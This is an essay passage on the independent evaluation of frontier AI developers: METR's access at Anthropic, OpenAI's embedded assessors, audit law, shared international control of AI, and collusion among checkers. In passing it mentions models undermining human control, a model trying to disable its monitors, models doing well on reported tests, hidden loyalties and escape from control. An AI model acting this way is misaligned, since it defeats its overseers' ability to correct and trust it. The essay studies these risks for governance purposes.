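In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

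METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In an October review, it examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw evidence, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than outsiders would have believed.

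Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the risk from AI that automates research was low. But METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers can see these disagreements because METR controls its own conclusions.

Readers of an outside assessment often cannot see the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, though withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings, but readers still have to trust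 METR about what the missing evidence showed.

In November, OpenAI announced a more limited programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one assessor's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
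|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve its staff |
| Who pays | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace, and says evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and workspace |
| Who may redact | Anthropic can require certain redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
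| Who can end the access | Anthropic | The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because a company's most capable models may be unreleased. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of the organisation that Transluce is examining.

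The other assessors have their own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Apollo can publicly explain the limits it worked under. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but called the assessors credible and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

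That is also the main weakness of these programmes. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its published criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but an evaluator who needs the company's permission to stay has a reason to hold back criticism.

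A law can make it harder for a company to end audits. In 2028, Illinois will become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, so a developer that dislikes an audit will not be able to stop them altogether. But if developers can choose, pay and replace their auditors, and decide what the auditors redact, the system could resemble Gujarat's old audit system, which was also compulsory. Illinois could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. It could also require an unredacted report to the state, so that developers could not cite trade secrets to withhold evidence from it.

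Even independent auditors would need to know what to measure. A college in Gujarat could take a second sample from the same factory outlet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Models may also have learned to do well on the tests that companies report. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature.

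Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims that evaluators can try to disprove. A developer might claim that its monitors would catch a model that tried to disable them, and evaluators could test this by staging such attempts. Apollo adds that evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence a company's decisions.

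### Sharing control of advanced AI

Auditors can expose abuse, but they cannot stop someone who controls both the most capable AI and the means of enforcing the law. Some researchers therefore want to divide control from the start. Forethought suggested in 2025 that an international AI project could learn from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

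Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964. The American company Comsat managed it and held about 61 per cent of the shares, so the United States controlled it at first. But the founding agreements were temporary and required a conference on permanent ones. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, a country's share of the votes depended on how much it used the network and was capped at 40 per cent. Important decisions needed the support of either four board members with two thirds of the votes or all but three board members.

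A country with 40 per cent of the votes could not make such a decision alone. It could block a two-thirds majority, but the others could still overrule it if nearly all of them agreed. A 40 per cent share would restrain a leading country more than Forethought's draft AI treaty, which would give the United States a majority of the votes.

The United States had a reason to share power over satellites, because a telephone network is worth more when more countries join it. A country that leads in AI may gain less from partners and could lose its lead by sharing models with them. It would be more likely to agree to share power if the partners controlled something it needed, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips.

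*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that legislatures and courts within a country should have access to powerful AI too, so that a president or regulator does not have a monopoly on it. A legislature could use its own systems to search a regulator's AI for hidden loyalties, or to check a forecast that officials used to justify an emergency power. This would work poorly if every branch bought its AI from the same company, since all the systems could have the same hidden loyalty.

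The legislature would also have to keep paying for its own experts. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 but closed it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. Members then relied more on agencies, outside researchers and lobbyists for technical advice.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside the people, the state and companies. It proposes dividing authority among the four so that each limits the others. However, an AI system is not an independent check on a company that can retrain it or switch it off. If nobody could do either, the system would be independent, but it would also be an enforcer that nobody could replace.

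### Does every checker need another checker?

Every check seems to need another, but checkers can end the regress by watching each other, as Hurwicz argued. Random checks also reduce how many people need watching. Suppose an auditor gains a bribe b for a false report, has a probability p of getting caught, and would then lose future work worth L. Honesty pays when

p × L > b

If an auditor has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught and would then lose future work worth 200,000 rupees, a bribe would have to exceed 40,000 rupees to be worth taking. That is close to the fee for an entire audit in Gujarat's experiment. A factory could try to bribe the second checker too, but the colleges that did the second checks visited unannounced, so the factory would not know when or whether it needed to.

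Mutual checking fails if the checkers gain more from silence than from exposing each other. Suppose three checkers split 90 a year equally for ignoring an abuse, and anyone who reports it receives a reward of 40. Reporting pays better if the arrangement would last only a year, but over five years each checker would get 150 for staying silent. Rotating the checkers shortens such arrangements, much as the reshuffling of genes in each generation breaks up groups of genes that cheat together. Adding checkers reduces each one's share and makes it more likely that someone will report the abuse.

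Governments can also reward the first member of a group to report the others. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses and meets its conditions. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. This works because the department is outside the cartel and can punish the members who stay silent.

Nobody outside the circle of Japan's nuclear regulators could check them effectively. One agency inspected power stations, and a separate commission was supposed to check its work. But the agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and regulators often deferred to the companies on technical questions. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, an independent inquiry appointed by parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that owned the plant. Having two regulators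 had not helped, because both had reasons to avoid embarrassing the industry.

AI evaluators could fall into a similar habit without anyone paying a bribe. There are few evaluators, many of them know each other, and METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator known for harsh reports might lose access to several companies at once. Having more evaluators would make collusion harder, but it would also make it easier for a company to find a lenient one, unless someone else chose its evaluator.
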